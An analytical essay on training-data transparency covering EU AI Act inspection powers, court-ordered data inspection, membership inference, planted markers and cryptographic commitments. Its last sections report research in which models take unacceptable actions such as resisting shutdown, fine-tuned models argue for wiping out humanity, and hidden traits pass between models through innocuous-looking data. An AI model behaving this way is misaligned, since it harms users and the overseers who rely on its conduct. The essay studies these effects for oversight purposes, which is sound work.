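Agencies must give reasons partly because they exercise power delegated by a legislature. In *Chenery*, the justices would not substitute a reason of their own because Congress had entrusted the decision to the SEC. No legislature delegated to OpenAI the power to choose its models' training data. A company may also act on motives that an agency may not. Coglianese and Lehr write that an agency's reasoning must go beyond "mere expediency, whim, or self-interest", whereas a company can drop a dataset simply because it costs too much to clean.

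This objection affects the standard of review more than the idea of requiring reasons. Legislatures already make private companies disclose facts about their training data, and could make them disclose reasons too without treating them as public bodies. But a court can compare an agency's reasons with the purposes of the statute it administers, whereas no statute sets a purpose for pre-training data. A reviewer could check a developer's reasons only against the developer's own stated aim, the evidence, and general laws on matters such as privacy and discrimination. A reason such as "We removed these pages because checking them was too expensive" ought to pass if it is true, but it would still be worth knowing, especially for the people whose pages were removed.

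The lack of a reviewer is a more serious problem. The EU template mainly covers what a developer did and seldom why, and California's law doesn't require reasons for filtering either. A developer that published records like the invented one would therefore be in the Olmo team's position, with readers but no forum in Bovens's sense. A journalist or a court could later hold the company to a dated statement, but the developer would still face much less scrutiny than an agency does, even though agencies often win in court.

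Sceptics also point out that anyone can invent reasons afterwards. A company can drop a dataset because it fears a lawsuit and later say that the text was of poor quality. Reasons should therefore count only if the developer recorded them at the time and tied them to material that someone else can inspect. The first condition is easy to enforce. Before training starts, the developer can publish a fingerprint of the record, a short code that is computed from the file and changes if anyone alters a single letter. When the developer later releases the record, anyone can recompute the code and confirm that the text is the same. Coglianese and Lehr mention similar cryptographic methods as a way for agencies to show that they applied their announced rules consistently.

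A fingerprint proves when a company wrote its reason, but a careful company could still file a false reason on the right day. In the census case, the dates of Ross's earlier efforts exposed the pretext, and his official memorandum alone would not have revealed them. An inspector therefore needs the drafts, the test results and ideally the chance to question staff. One sign of pretext would be a quality test that the team ran only after the lawyers had objected to the dataset.

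Companies might respond by writing less down. Under *Chenery*, an agency that leaves out a necessary finding loses in court, even if it could easily have made that finding. A law for developers could discourage missing records in the same way, by treating an unrecorded decision as an unexplained one and penalizing it. Without such a rule, a developer that keeps honest records would be easier to sue than one that keeps none.

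### Explanation as a substitute for disclosure

The legal scholar Hannah Bloch-Wehba criticises both disclosure law and explanations. In the Knight Institute's *Transparency's AI Problem*, she argues that the Freedom of Information Act fails mainly because it does not cover private companies. After the space shuttle Columbia broke up in 2003, NASA received dozens of requests for documents, but the shuttle's main contractor did not have to release its records. Much of the government's AI now has the same problem. In one study of federal agencies, nearly half of 157 uses of AI came from commercial vendors or from partnerships with private organisations. Agencies often don't control the vendor's code or the training data, and vendors can claim trade secrecy over whatever the agencies do hold. Congress passed the law to help citizens and journalists, but businesses make the overwhelming majority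 of requests.

She does not conclude that explanations should replace disclosure. She argues that if accountability means only explaining procedures, a developer keeps most of its discretion, gives up none of its secrets and never has to involve the public. Technology companies have resisted disclosure and welcomed this narrower idea of accountability. Her criticism also applies to the invented record, because its author chose which side effects to measure. Nobody outside the company asked, for example, how the filter affected survivors of sexual abuse who had written about their experiences.

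*Access to Algorithms* (Bloch-Wehba, 2020) defends traditional disclosure on practical grounds. The people whom a government algorithm harms often cannot afford a legal fight over its reasons. Disclosure law lets a newspaper take on that fight, because anyone can request a document without showing that a decision affected them. A duty to give reasons only to affected people would not help the newspaper. This is a reason to publish the reasons to everyone, and to keep some fishbowl disclosure so that outsiders can notice decisions that nobody thought to explain.

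Some of her proposals would also help with the missing reviewer. A government that buys an AI system can require openness in the contract and prefer vendors that don't invoke trade secrecy. A 2020 Washington state law requires an agency to write an accountability report before adopting facial recognition, and to accept public comments and hold at least three community meetings before finalizing the report. If the invented developer had circulated a draft in February, the charity could have argued for the 0.95 cut-off while the team could still easily change it. Few laboratories would welcome public meetings about their filters, but a few weeks of comment from invited health, legal and community groups would be a modest delay for a decision about 60 million pages. It would also give the team the informed audience that Lerner and Tetlock recommend.

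Even a good explanation can fail to address people's objection. Bloch-Wehba observes that people who live under algorithmic policing usually want the police not to make a decision at all, rather than to explain it. Similarly, an author who never agreed to let a company train on her novels may still object after the company carefully explains how it ranked them for quality. Reasons help most when outsiders accept that the developer has a choice to make and want to know whether it chose well. If they dispute its right to use the material at all, they need to know whether their work is in the data, and then they need a court or legislature to settle the dispute.

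## The case for confidential access, and how disclosures can be checked

An author who sues a developer for training on her novels must first prove that it did so, and the developer usually holds the evidence. Matulionyte points out in *AI, Copyright and Data Transparency* that keeping this evidence secret also hampers authors who would rather sell a licence than sue, because they too need to know what the developer uses.

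A case before the EU's highest court shows the problem. Like Company, an online news publisher, sued Google in Hungary over the Gemini chatbot. According to the Kluwer Copyright Blog's *First Reflections on AG Szpunar’s Opinion in Like Company*, this is the first dispute over generative AI and copyright to reach that court. Szpunar (2026), in *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, advises the judges that the questions about training are hypothetical, partly because nothing supports the assumption that Google trained its models on the company's articles. He also thinks that training is not an online use of a press publication. Yet he accepts that the chatbot presumably used the articles to answer people's questions. Only Google can search the training data for the articles, whereas anyone can see the chatbot's answers.

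Shen and colleagues judge that even the simple facts California asks for, such as a rough number of data points or whether the data includes personal information, are too general to verify from the model alone. Someone therefore has to look at the data, but it can stay confidential. A regulator can confirm that a summary is true without republishing hospital records, breaking a licence or revealing data filters to competitors. They can also ask follow-up questions and insist on answers, which nobody who downloads the Olmo files can do.

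Inspectors can check some disclosures by reading a random sample of the data. Suppose a developer reports that 40 percent of its 2 billion pages are news, and an inspector draws 10,000 pages at random. The margin of error for a share p in a sample of n pages is about 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), or one percentage point in this case, which is small enough to detect a serious misstatement. Sampling is much less reliable for finding rare content. If none of the 10,000 pages contains a medical record, the inspector can be 95 percent confident that the true share is below about 3/n, or 0.03 percent, but the dataset could still hold about 600,000 pages with medical records. Answering questions about one author or one patient therefore requires searching the whole dataset.

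### What the EU can demand

Under *Article 91* of the AI Act, the European Commission can look beyond the public summary of a general-purpose model by requesting the documentation that its developer must keep and any additional information needed to assess compliance. In each request, the Commission must warn of fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. A company's lawyers may reply on its behalf, but the company remains responsible for what they write. A scientific panel of independent experts can ask the Commission to make a request if the panel gives good reasons. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, national authorities can also ask for one if they need the information for their own supervision.

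If the answers are insufficient, or if the AI Office wants to investigate systemic risks, *Article 92* lets it evaluate the model itself or through independent experts. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the access the Commission can demand, including access to the source code, weights and hosting infrastructure, and the ability to inspect and change the system's state while it runs. This access can match or exceed that of the company's own employees. The Commission can also make the company switch off any logs that would reveal what the inspectors looked at.

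Neither Article 92 nor the regulation's list of types of access mentions training data. The Commission could request it as additional information under Article 91, or argue that it needs the data for an evaluation. A developer could reply that the power to evaluate covers the model, and that a dataset is not part of a model. The Commission's power is even more limited on copyright, because under Recital 108 the AI Office should monitor compliance without assessing the training data work by work. Mondaq's *European Commission Releases Mandatory Template for Public Disclosure of AI Training Data* notes that the Commission can still act on complaints and on alerts from the scientific panel.

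The Act is far more explicit about high-risk systems. Once its rules for those systems apply, Article 74 will require providers to give national authorities full access to the training, validation and testing data they need for their tasks. The Act has no equivalent provision for the general-purpose models on which many high-risk systems may depend. A company that builds hospital software on someone else's model may therefore be able to show an inspector only the data it added itself.

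### The requests of August 2026

The AI Office began using these powers about three weeks after they took effect. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents providers, reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026. They were titled "Simple request for information" and included extra questions for developers of models that pose systemic risk.

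Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* describes two sets of questions from the EU. Some developers of the most advanced models had to explain how they prevent people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, how they handle outside safety recommendations, and how they monitor use after release. Separately, the EU asked more than 30 companies how they comply with its copyright rules. These companies had not published a training data summary or had not answered its informal questions about copyright. As reported, the EU asked companies to explain their practices and did not ask for the data.

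A company that fails to answer the Commission's first request can expect a second, and the Commission can fine it for ignoring the second. The Commission can also restrict a model's access to the market, as Stan reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, said she was ready to take every step needed to make companies comply, according to Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026).

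In October the broadcaster Euronews reported that the EU AI Office had sent information requests to OpenAI and Anthropic because it found the documents they had volunteered about two hacking incidents insufficient. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which relays that report, adds that legal experts dispute whether the AI Act covers those incidents.

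None of these accounts mentions a fine or any finding about a company's training data, but the number of published summaries roughly doubled between August and December. The requests may have helped, though the new threat of fines alone could have had the same effect. Mätzler notes that the office also opened a channel for whistleblowers. This may matter more for training data than the questionnaires do, because an engineer who knows that a summary omits a dataset now has somewhere to report it.

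### Inspection by court order

Courts have let outsiders search training data directly. In *Tremblay v. OpenAI*, which authors filed in California in 2023, the federal court allowed the authors' side to inspect OpenAI's training data. The 2024 protocol provided for inspection in a secured room, on a computer with no internet connection. Those inspecting the data could take notes but could not copy the data into them.

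The *New York Times* obtained a similar inspection in its own suit against OpenAI. In a November 2024 letter to the court, lawyers for the *Times* and the *Daily News* said that they and their experts had spent more than 150 hours searching the data on virtual machines set up by OpenAI, and that OpenAI's engineers had then erased the search data on one machine. According to the letter, OpenAI recovered much of the data but not the original folder structure and file names, so the lawyers could no longer use it to show where their clients' articles had been used. The lawyers said they had no reason to think the erasure was intentional, and OpenAI disputed their account. Inspectors who work on a developer's machines depend on the developer to preserve their results.

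A lawsuit has a clear advantage over a regulator's visit because the people searching badly want to find something. They can also turn to a judge if the other side stalls. But an author needs a great deal of money, or a lawyer willing to take a risk, to reach the secured room. Her lawyers will look for her books, not other people's medical records. Their findings usually stay confidential until they file them in open court, which they may never do if the case settles.

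### Why a phrase search can miss a book

Shen and colleagues worry that an inspector at that computer will probably search for sentences from the book and judge by the matches whether the developer used it. *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025), which one of them, Ken Liu, wrote with other colleagues, had already shown how unreliable this test is.

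Liu's team trained a model and noted passages that it could complete word for word. They then deleted every training sample that shared a string of a set length with any of those passages, and trained a new model from scratch. The new model could still complete some of the passages. For some of these, near-copies had survived the deletion because small differences interrupted the matching strings. For others, shorter overlaps were enough. The team also built datasets that taught a model a chosen passage without containing any long piece of it.

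If an inspector counts a book as present only when the data contains 50 of its words in a row, a developer could cut each chapter into overlapping 30-word pieces, surround each piece with unrelated text, and train on the result. Searches for 50-word passages would find nothing, yet the model could learn to join the pieces together. Searching for five words instead would find the pieces, but also millions of other pages that happen to share a common phrase with the book.

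A long match is still strong evidence that the text is in the data, but an empty search is only weak evidence that it isn't. Even when a model recites a paragraph, a search of the files may not find it. Shen and colleagues want tests that can recognise paraphrases and translations, and definitions of "use" that take account of how the developer processed its data. An inspector should ask to see the processing code as well as the files, since a developer would find it hard to give an innocent explanation for a program that splits novels into 30-word pieces.

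### Access for vetted researchers

Regulators and litigants look for breaches of the law, but researchers may ask broader questions, such as whether a dataset underrepresents a dialect. The EU already has a system for giving researchers confidential data. The Digital Services Act obliges online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to provide data to vetted researchers who study systemic risks, such as threats to elections or public health.

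A national regulator decides who qualifies, so the platform cannot pick friendly academics. Applicants must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose who funds them and show that they can keep the data secure. They must also commit to publishing their results free of charge. A platform can object that a request would expose trade secrets, but it must then propose another way to supply suitable data.

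Shen and colleagues cite this law as an example of subset access. It could help researchers studying how a social network recommends posts, but it doesn't require a language model developer to give researchers access unless the Commission designates one of the developer's services as a very large platform or search engine. The AI Act has no equivalent. Its scientific panel can prompt requests for information, but university researchers have no right to answers about pre-training data. Extending the scheme to large AI developers would be a fairly modest reform, since the vetting procedure already exists, though training data would need tighter security than most platform statistics.

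### A service that answers yes or no

A photographer who wants to know whether her pictures were used in training needs a yes-or-no answer to a membership query, not a research project. Developers still have no duty to give her that answer. The EU may get a chance to change this. The Commission is reviewing whether rightsholders have adequate access to information about training data, and a targeted legislative proposal could follow in early 2027, according to MLex's *Copyright-AI licensing, remuneration, deepfakes, online piracy open for input in EU* (2026).

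Search indexes such as Infini-gram mini already provide much of the technology for text. A service built on one might work as follows.

1. The developer indexes everything it collected, including what its filters later removed, and records which documents reached training. Copyright owners may care about both, and Szpunar discusses copying in the stages before training as well as in training itself.
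2. A person submits a text or a web address and shows some connection to it. Without this step, a nosy employer could ask whether an employee's name appears in posts from a forum for HIV patients. A competitor could submit a million addresses and reconstruct the developer's list of sources, so the service would also need a limit on the number of requests.
3. The service ignores differences in capitals, spacing and punctuation, cuts the text into overlapping strings and looks up each one.
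4. It returns the share of strings that it found and whether they came from the same document. Shen and colleagues note that a clear answer depends on how long and how unusual the text is. A match for a famous line of poetry means little, while a match for three pages of an obscure blog means a lot.

Pictures would need a different index that recognises cropped or compressed copies. The third step would still miss chopped and paraphrased text, for the reasons Liu's team found.

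A developer that runs its own service could also lie. An inspector with access to the data could test for this by drawing 300 documents at random and submitting them under ordinary names. If the developer had left 1 percent of its documents out of the index, the chance of at least one false "no" would be 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95 percent. But the inspector can only draw from the files the developer hands over, so the test would miss a dataset hidden from both the index and the inspector. Shen and colleagues consider omissions very hard to detect, because someone has to know what to look for. A whistleblower, or evidence from the model itself, can therefore be more useful than another inspection.

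### Checks that need no access to the data

Outsiders can look for that evidence without seeing a single file. The methods differ in how much preparation and cooperation they require.

| Check | What it requires | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Membership inference | The probabilities that the model gives to words, and similar text that the developer cannot have used | That the developer probably used some of a large collection | Reliably, whether it used one particular document |
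| Planted marker | A random string that the owner adds to many documents before a crawler copies them | That the model trained on text with the marker in it | That the developer did not use the text, if it finds no trace |
| Cryptographic commitment | A code that the developer publishes before training | That a file is one the developer committed to, unchanged | By itself, that the developer used no other files |

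Membership inference works because models usually predict text better if they were trained on it. A common score is the average loss, L = −(1/n) × Σ log p(tᵢ | t₁ … tᵢ₋₁), where n is the number of tokens in the text and p is the probability the model assigns to each token given the ones before it. Training lowers the loss on the training data, so an unusually low loss suggests that the text was in it. But the loss may also be low because the text is easy to predict, as a weather report is. The tester therefore has to compare the text with similar text that cannot have been in the training data.

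*Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (Duan et al., 2024) tested several methods of this kind on models whose training data is public. In most settings, the methods barely beat guessing. Large models are trained on an enormous number of documents, most of them used only a few times, so each has little effect on the model. Much of the text in any document also appears elsewhere. The paper also found that some apparent successes came from comparing older texts with newer ones, so the test was partly detecting when the texts were written.

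Even a much better test would mislead someone who searched a large archive for the few articles that a developer had used. Suppose the test flags 80 percent of the articles that the developer used and wrongly flags 5 percent of the rest. If a publisher tests 10,000 articles, of which the developer used 100, the test flags 80 of those and 495 others, so about six out of seven flags are false. The test works better on whole collections. If it flags 20 percent of a newspaper's published articles but only 5 percent of comparable unpublished ones, the newspaper has good reason to ask the developer for an explanation, although it still can't tell which articles the developer used. Many commercial services also withhold the probabilities that the method needs.

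Planted markers give the owner a better comparison. Wei, Wang and Jia describe the idea in *Proving Membership in LLM Pretraining Data via Data Watermarks* (2024). A website's owner picks a random string, adds it to many pages before publishing them, and keeps a list of, say, 999 other strings that she could have picked. When a new model comes out, she measures its loss on all 1,000. If the model never saw her pages, her string has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of having the lowest loss. The test therefore has a known false positive rate, which ordinary membership inference cannot guarantee.

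Shen and colleagues overstate slightly when they call markers an indisputable way to verify the use of data, because a marker cannot show whether the developer crawled the owner's site or got the pages from someone else's copy. Markers also cannot help with a novel that pirates copied ten years ago. A developer that removes odd strings or repeated text when cleaning its data may erase markers unintentionally. Markers also have to be repeated many times. When Wei and colleagues looked for naturally occurring random strings in BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters, they could reliably detect only those that had appeared at least 90 times in the training data. A newspaper can repeat a marker that often, but the photographer with a small site may not be able to.

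A cryptographic commitment requires the developer's cooperation. Before training, the developer computes a fingerprint of every document, combines the fingerprints in pairs, and fingerprints each pair. It repeats this until one short code remains, then publishes that code, which reveals nothing useful about the data. To prove later that a document belongs to the set, the developer supplies the neighbouring fingerprint at each level, and anyone can recompute the final code and compare it with the published one. For the 3.2 billion documents behind the largest OLMo 2 model, a proof would need only 32 fingerprints.

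The main drawback is that fingerprints match only identical text. If an author's copy of a novel differs from the developer's by one comma, the author will get no match, even though the developer has the whole text. Shen and colleagues suspect that cryptography may mostly suit items with a single exact form, such as metadata and the times of training runs.

A commitment also doesn't prove that the developer trained on those files and no others. To show that, the developer would have to prove that every training step used only data consistent with the published code, and researchers are still looking for ways to make such proofs affordable and secure. The 2023 paper *Proof-of-learning is currently more broken than you think* examines one proposal, called proof-of-learning. Developers could also train inside a sealed part of a chip that certifies which program is running and releases the data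 only to that program. Repeatable training steps, as used in the OPEN-1B project, are another option, but in that project anyone can download the data and check.

A plain commitment would still be useful in the meantime, because it takes almost no effort and would make confidential inspection more reliable. An inspector who arrives two years after training could confirm that the developer had not swapped or deleted files since. If she then found a marker in the model but not in the committed files, she would have good reason to ask about other datasets.

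### Who inspects, and what the public learns

Critics of confidential access fear that inspectors will become too close to the companies they inspect. People who understand training pipelines have often worked at an AI laboratory or hope to. The EU's new implementing regulation addresses part of this problem. The Commission must consider whether an expert shares owners, managers or staff with a developer and whether the two had a contract in at least the previous 12 months, and every expert must declare their interests. But the article on experts sets no waiting period before an expert can work for the company they inspected. It also lets that company raise concerns about an expert's independence, but not authors or patients who might fear that the expert favors the company.

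Several kinds of inspector probably offer better protection than any declaration. A laboratory might win over one agency, but it will find it harder to win over an agency, a plaintiff's lawyers and a university team at once.

Shen and colleagues write that government agencies also have few if any AI experts, and that the bodies that handle privacy and consumer protection probably lack the capacity to investigate a misleading data disclosure. Even food labelling agencies, which employ many scientists, have found it too costly to check a significant number of products. The AI Office can at least hire outside experts, and has appointed a lead scientific adviser. The shortage of experts is also a reason to prefer routine checks. Running a few hundred test queries or checking a random sample of pages takes much less skill than reconstructing how a developer built its dataset, and an agency could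 do it for a different company every month.

The most serious objection is that the public may never hear what the inspectors found. With some exceptions, the implementing regulation forbids the Commission to disclose business secrets from its proceedings. The only people outside the Commission who may read the unredacted file are named lawyers, economists and technical experts whom the accused company has engaged. A business that builds on a model and complains about its developer must get a chance to comment before the Commission closes the case, but the regulation gives no such chance to a novelist who complains. Outsiders cannot tell whether an agency inspected a dataset and found nothing wrong or never opened it.

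One proposed remedy is for a third party to examine a dataset and publicly certify it. Matulionyte considers certification as an alternative to publishing data or summaries, but finds that it too faces problems of cost, feasibility and effectiveness. Readers of a certificate also learn only that the dataset passed.

A better remedy is to publish the inspectors' conclusions and methods but not the data. Vetted researchers are already expected to do this under the Digital Services Act, and the Commission can ask companies to mark the secrets in its decisions so that it can publish the rest. A useful report would need to reveal little, as this invented example shows: "In May, three inspectors searched the training data for 2,000 websites whose owners had opted out before the crawl. They found pages from 61. The developer's crawler had misread one type of opt-out, and the developer will delete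 the pages before it trains its next model. The developer refused to show them the data it had licensed." A publisher can learn from this how often the opt-outs failed and ask whether her site was one of the 61. Journalists can ask about the refusal. If the developer had committed to its files before training, a second team could repeat the search to check the number.

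## What training data can tell an outsider about a model's behaviour

An inspector who finds opted-out pages in a dataset has found a broken promise, whether or not those pages affected the model. Safety researchers want to predict or explain what a model does, so the data is useful to them only if it helps with that. The evidence suggests that training data is a fairly good guide to what a model knows, but a much poorer one to how it tends to act.

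### A word list and the English it removed

Google built C4 from one month's crawl of the web. To remove offensive language, it deleted every page that contained a word on a public list of "bad" words, which includes "sex" as well as slurs. In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) compared the dataset with a version made without this filter. The filter removed 30 million of 395 million pages but about a fifth of the text, presumably because a long page has more chances to contain a listed word.

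The researchers sorted 100,000 of the deleted pages into 50 groups by vocabulary. Only 16 groups, with 31 percent of the pages, were largely sexual. Others dealt with medicine, science, law or politics. The researchers also used a statistical model, built from 60 million tweets and US census data, to estimate which variety of English each page was in. The filter had removed 42 percent of the pages in African American English and 32 percent of those in Hispanic-aligned English, compared with 6.2 percent in White-aligned English and 7.2 percent in the remaining category.

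The table sets out what each form of disclosure would have revealed about this filter.

| Disclosure | What it would have revealed | What outsiders would still not know |
|---|---|---|
| The finished dataset | Fewer than one page in a thousand is in African American English | Whether the filter, the crawler or something else caused this |
| The dataset and the code to rebuild it | The word list and, after a rebuild costing thousands of dollars, the removal rates | Why Google chose that list |
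| Datasheet | That a word list removed pages, and whether the makers kept the originals | The rates, unless the makers had measured them |
| Aggregate summary | At most, that the developer filtered offensive text | Which words it used, and whose pages it lost |
| Reasoned explanation | The aim, the alternatives considered, and that the list came from a search engine, which used it to keep rude words out of its suggestions | Any side effect that nobody thought to measure |

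Outsiders found the rates because they could compare the text before and after filtering. Dodge and colleagues therefore want documentation of web datasets to cover what the makers excluded as well as what they kept. An inspector with confidential access could also have found the rates if the company had kept the deleted pages.

These findings describe the data, and what they imply about a model's behaviour is less certain. Dodge and colleagues expect models trained on C4 to do worse on text by and about the groups whose pages the filter removed. That is plausible, but they did not test it by training models with and without the filter. Their figures also suggest that the filter explains only part of the scarcity of African American English, which makes up 0.07 percent of the finished dataset and would make up only about 0.11 percent if every deleted page were restored. Most of the scarcity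 must come from elsewhere, perhaps the crawl, the language detector, or the dialect model, which was trained on tweets and may not recognise the dialect in longer writing.

Researchers tested a question-answering model based on T5, which was trained on C4, by having it choose between two ethnicities in each of 294,000 questions, some flattering and some not. The model favoured "Jewish" and disfavoured "Arab" more than almost any other ethnicity. In C4, 73.2 percent of the emotionally loaded words in paragraphs mentioning "Jewish" were positive, compared with 65.7 percent for "Arab". The two patterns match, but the researchers say they have not shown that one caused the other.

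A developer can also offset a skewed dataset by giving some pages extra weight, and Shen and colleagues note that no transparency requirement covers weighting built into the training algorithm. An overseer who sees the dataset but not the weighting could therefore overestimate a model's bias or miss it. To raise African American English from 0.07 to 1 percent of C4 through weighting, a developer would have to count each page in that dialect about 14 times, twice the Olmo team's cap on repeats. Even then, weighting would not restore subjects that appeared only on deleted pages.

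### Filtering can remove knowledge

The best evidence that data determines behaviour comes from experiments that remove a subject before training. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models of 6.9 billion parameters on the same web text with and without pages about biology that could be relevant to weapons. Their stricter filter was crude, removing any page with at least two terms from a list, or about 8 percent of all pages. On one version of a test of that knowledge, the filtered models did no better than chance, but they kept their general abilities. When the team then tried to teach them the subject with 300 million tokens of relevant text, the filtered models resisted more than ten times as long as models given safeguards after pre-training.

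Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tested filtering on medicine, a harmless stand-in for dangerous subjects. They blocked their models from learning individual medical words and phrases but left the rest of each page in place. Their largest model scored about as well as guessing on two sets of medical exam questions and did not get noticeably worse in other subjects. It predicted medical text no better than an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. When they removed whole pages instead, the equivalent unfiltered model needed about one thirtieth of the computing power. Two developers could therefore both truthfully report that they had filtered out medical content, even if one filter was over 200 times as effective as the other by this measure.

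An overseer who can confirm that a subject is missing from the training data learns something useful about what the model knows. But small amounts of material are easy to miss. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, picked up some French although its makers had selected English pages, because a few of those pages quoted French sentences. A model can also use facts that it never learned in training. When O'Brien and colleagues put a relevant passage in the prompt, their filtered models answered questions about it well, so an overseer can infer little from a clean dataset about a product that can search the web.

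Several leading developers have mentioned filtering their pre-training data for harmful content. O'Brien and colleagues found that none had said precisely what it removed, how much it removed, or how it judged the result. Developers have good reason to withhold the removed pages, because those are the dangerous ones. O'Brien's team published its models and code but withheld the pages it had removed. Removal rates and test results are much less risky to publish, and inspectors could confidentially check them against the removed pages.

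### Tendencies are harder to predict

Removing examples of bad conduct from training data works less reliably than removing facts. O'Brien and colleagues discuss two earlier projects that filtered out toxic and other harmful text. After safety training, their models were sometimes easier to manipulate than models trained on unfiltered data. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works well for precise knowledge found in a small part of the data. Tendencies such as rudeness or a willingness to help with anything don't depend on particular facts, and a model may have to recognise bad behaviour to avoid it.

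Pre-training data still influences a model's tendencies. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested in *Alignment Pretraining* whether models behave worse because they are trained on so much text about dangerous AI. They trained four 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch and varied only the text about AI. Each model then answered questions that put it in a difficult situation, such as facing a shutdown, and offered one acceptable and one unacceptable action. The team used other models to write the added documents, which made up about 1 percent of the training text and described AI systems in the situations covered by one set of questions. A second set of questions had no matching documents.

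| Training data | Unacceptable choices, matched questions | Unacceptable choices, other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

One percent of the data therefore made a large difference, though it was still billions of tokens. Guessing would produce 50 percent, so the first row may reflect guessing more than a tendency towards misconduct. The third row is harder to explain if models simply imitate whatever they read, because the bad examples had a modest effect on the matched questions and none on the others.

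The team then gave all four models the same post-training. With an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model from the first row still took the unacceptable action 34 percent of the time, compared with 9 percent for the model from the last row, so the effect of pre-training lasted. But the model trained on extra stories about badly behaved AI now did better than the one trained on ordinary web text, so someone ranking the finished models by their pre-training data would have put those two in the wrong order.

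Post-training can also change a model's behaviour in ways that seem to have little to do with the training data. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o only on computer code with security flaws. The resulting model gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, and sometimes argued for wiping out humanity. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. Someone who read the dataset might have predicted that the model would write flawed code, but could hardly have predicted its harmful answers on other subjects.

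The same data does not have this effect on every model. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight open models on each of thirteen datasets known to cause the problem. They tested eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception and discrimination, and left out any question on the same subject as the training data. They scored each kind as (r′ − r)/(1 − r), where r is the rate of bad answers before fine-tuning and r′ is the rate after. A model that went from 20 to 60 percent would score 0.5, because its rate rose by half of the possible increase. Averaged over all the datasets, the models' scores ranged from 0.001 to 0.565.

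The results at both extremes need some caution, because the training method applied to only part of the most resistant model, and the most susceptible one also lost general ability, which can look like bad behaviour. The models in between still ranged from 0.079 to 0.306, almost a fourfold difference. The training procedure matters as well. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, another study from 2026, found consistent emergent misalignment in only two of twelve open models, and reports that stopping the training earlier usually prevented it with little loss of task performance. It also found that the effect was worse in larger models, whereas Domingues and colleagues saw no clear relationship with size.

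The starting model also offers some clues about behaviour after fine-tuning. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) could use a model's internal activity on a question before fine-tuning to partly predict how well it would answer that question afterwards. An outsider with only the dataset would have neither the internal activity nor the training settings.

### Traits that no reader can see

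In cases of emergent misalignment, a careful reader can at least find something wrong in the training data. In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues described a stranger effect, subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) repeated the basic experiment in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. They told a teacher model that it loved a certain animal and had it continue lists of random three-digit numbers. They discarded any output that contained anything else, then trained a student model on 10,000 of the remaining lists. The student never received the instruction, yet it often named the same animal as its favourite.

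Neither a person nor an AI judge would find much in such data. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) uses the broader term "covert influence" for cases where the training data shows little or no trace of the trait. The teacher doesn't have to write the data. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes a method that scores existing examples by how well they agree with the biased teacher and keeps some of them. A datasheet could then truthfully list a well-known public dataset as the source of every example. *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports the effect in models that handle images, where it grows stronger with more data from the teacher.

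How often this happens outside a laboratory is unclear. Nief and colleagues consider it a fragile by-product of LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small add-on. The effect disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the wording around the question. In one set of tests, a student model whose teacher favoured wolves mentioned them in up to 50 percent of its answers when the test opened with the same standing instruction as the training, but in no more than 13 percent without that instruction. The untrained model mentioned wolves in 9 percent of its answers. However, Cloud and colleagues had found strong and consistent effects in OpenAI's models using the company's own fine-tuning service, whose methods are secret.

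The effect is also most consistent when teacher and student derive from the same model. This narrows the risk, but the risk is not remote, because developers often train models on text from their own earlier ones. If the Apertus team's suspicion about why its models claim to come from another company is correct, that would be an example from ordinary training.

Readers cannot see the trait in the data, but researchers have partly located it. Nief and colleagues describe work by Simon Schrodi's group, which compared the teacher's predictions with the student's and found that the trait passed to the student through the few numbers on which the two disagreed. When the group left those numbers out of training, the effect disappeared. To repeat this, an outsider would need to know which model wrote the data and what instructions it was given, and the EU template does not cover the instructions.

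### Forecasting behaviour from a dataset

*Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested how well a forecaster could predict, from the training data and a description of the model, whether fine-tuning would clearly increase a given bad behaviour. The researchers fine-tuned 17 models on 32 datasets and measured 16 kinds of bad behaviour, such as flattery and deception, before and after.

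Leading AI models did badly when they read 100 examples of the training data and estimated how likely a behaviour was to increase. The standard score is the chance that a case where the behaviour increased receives a higher estimate than one where it did not, so guessing would score 0.5. The AI models scored between 0.48 and 0.65. The researchers did not test people, who may do better, but a journalist with a sample of the data has no obvious advantage over these systems.

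A more elaborate method reached 0.80. One AI system searched the whole dataset and wrote a report on its flaws, and another rated how strongly and broadly those flaws pushed towards misconduct. A simple formula combined the ratings with the model's behaviour before training and with how often each problem had appeared in earlier fine-tuning runs. The researchers found that the choice of dataset mattered more than the choice of model or behaviour. This is the best evidence that reading post-training data can be worthwhile, though it is slightly at odds with the large differences between models that Domingues and colleagues found.

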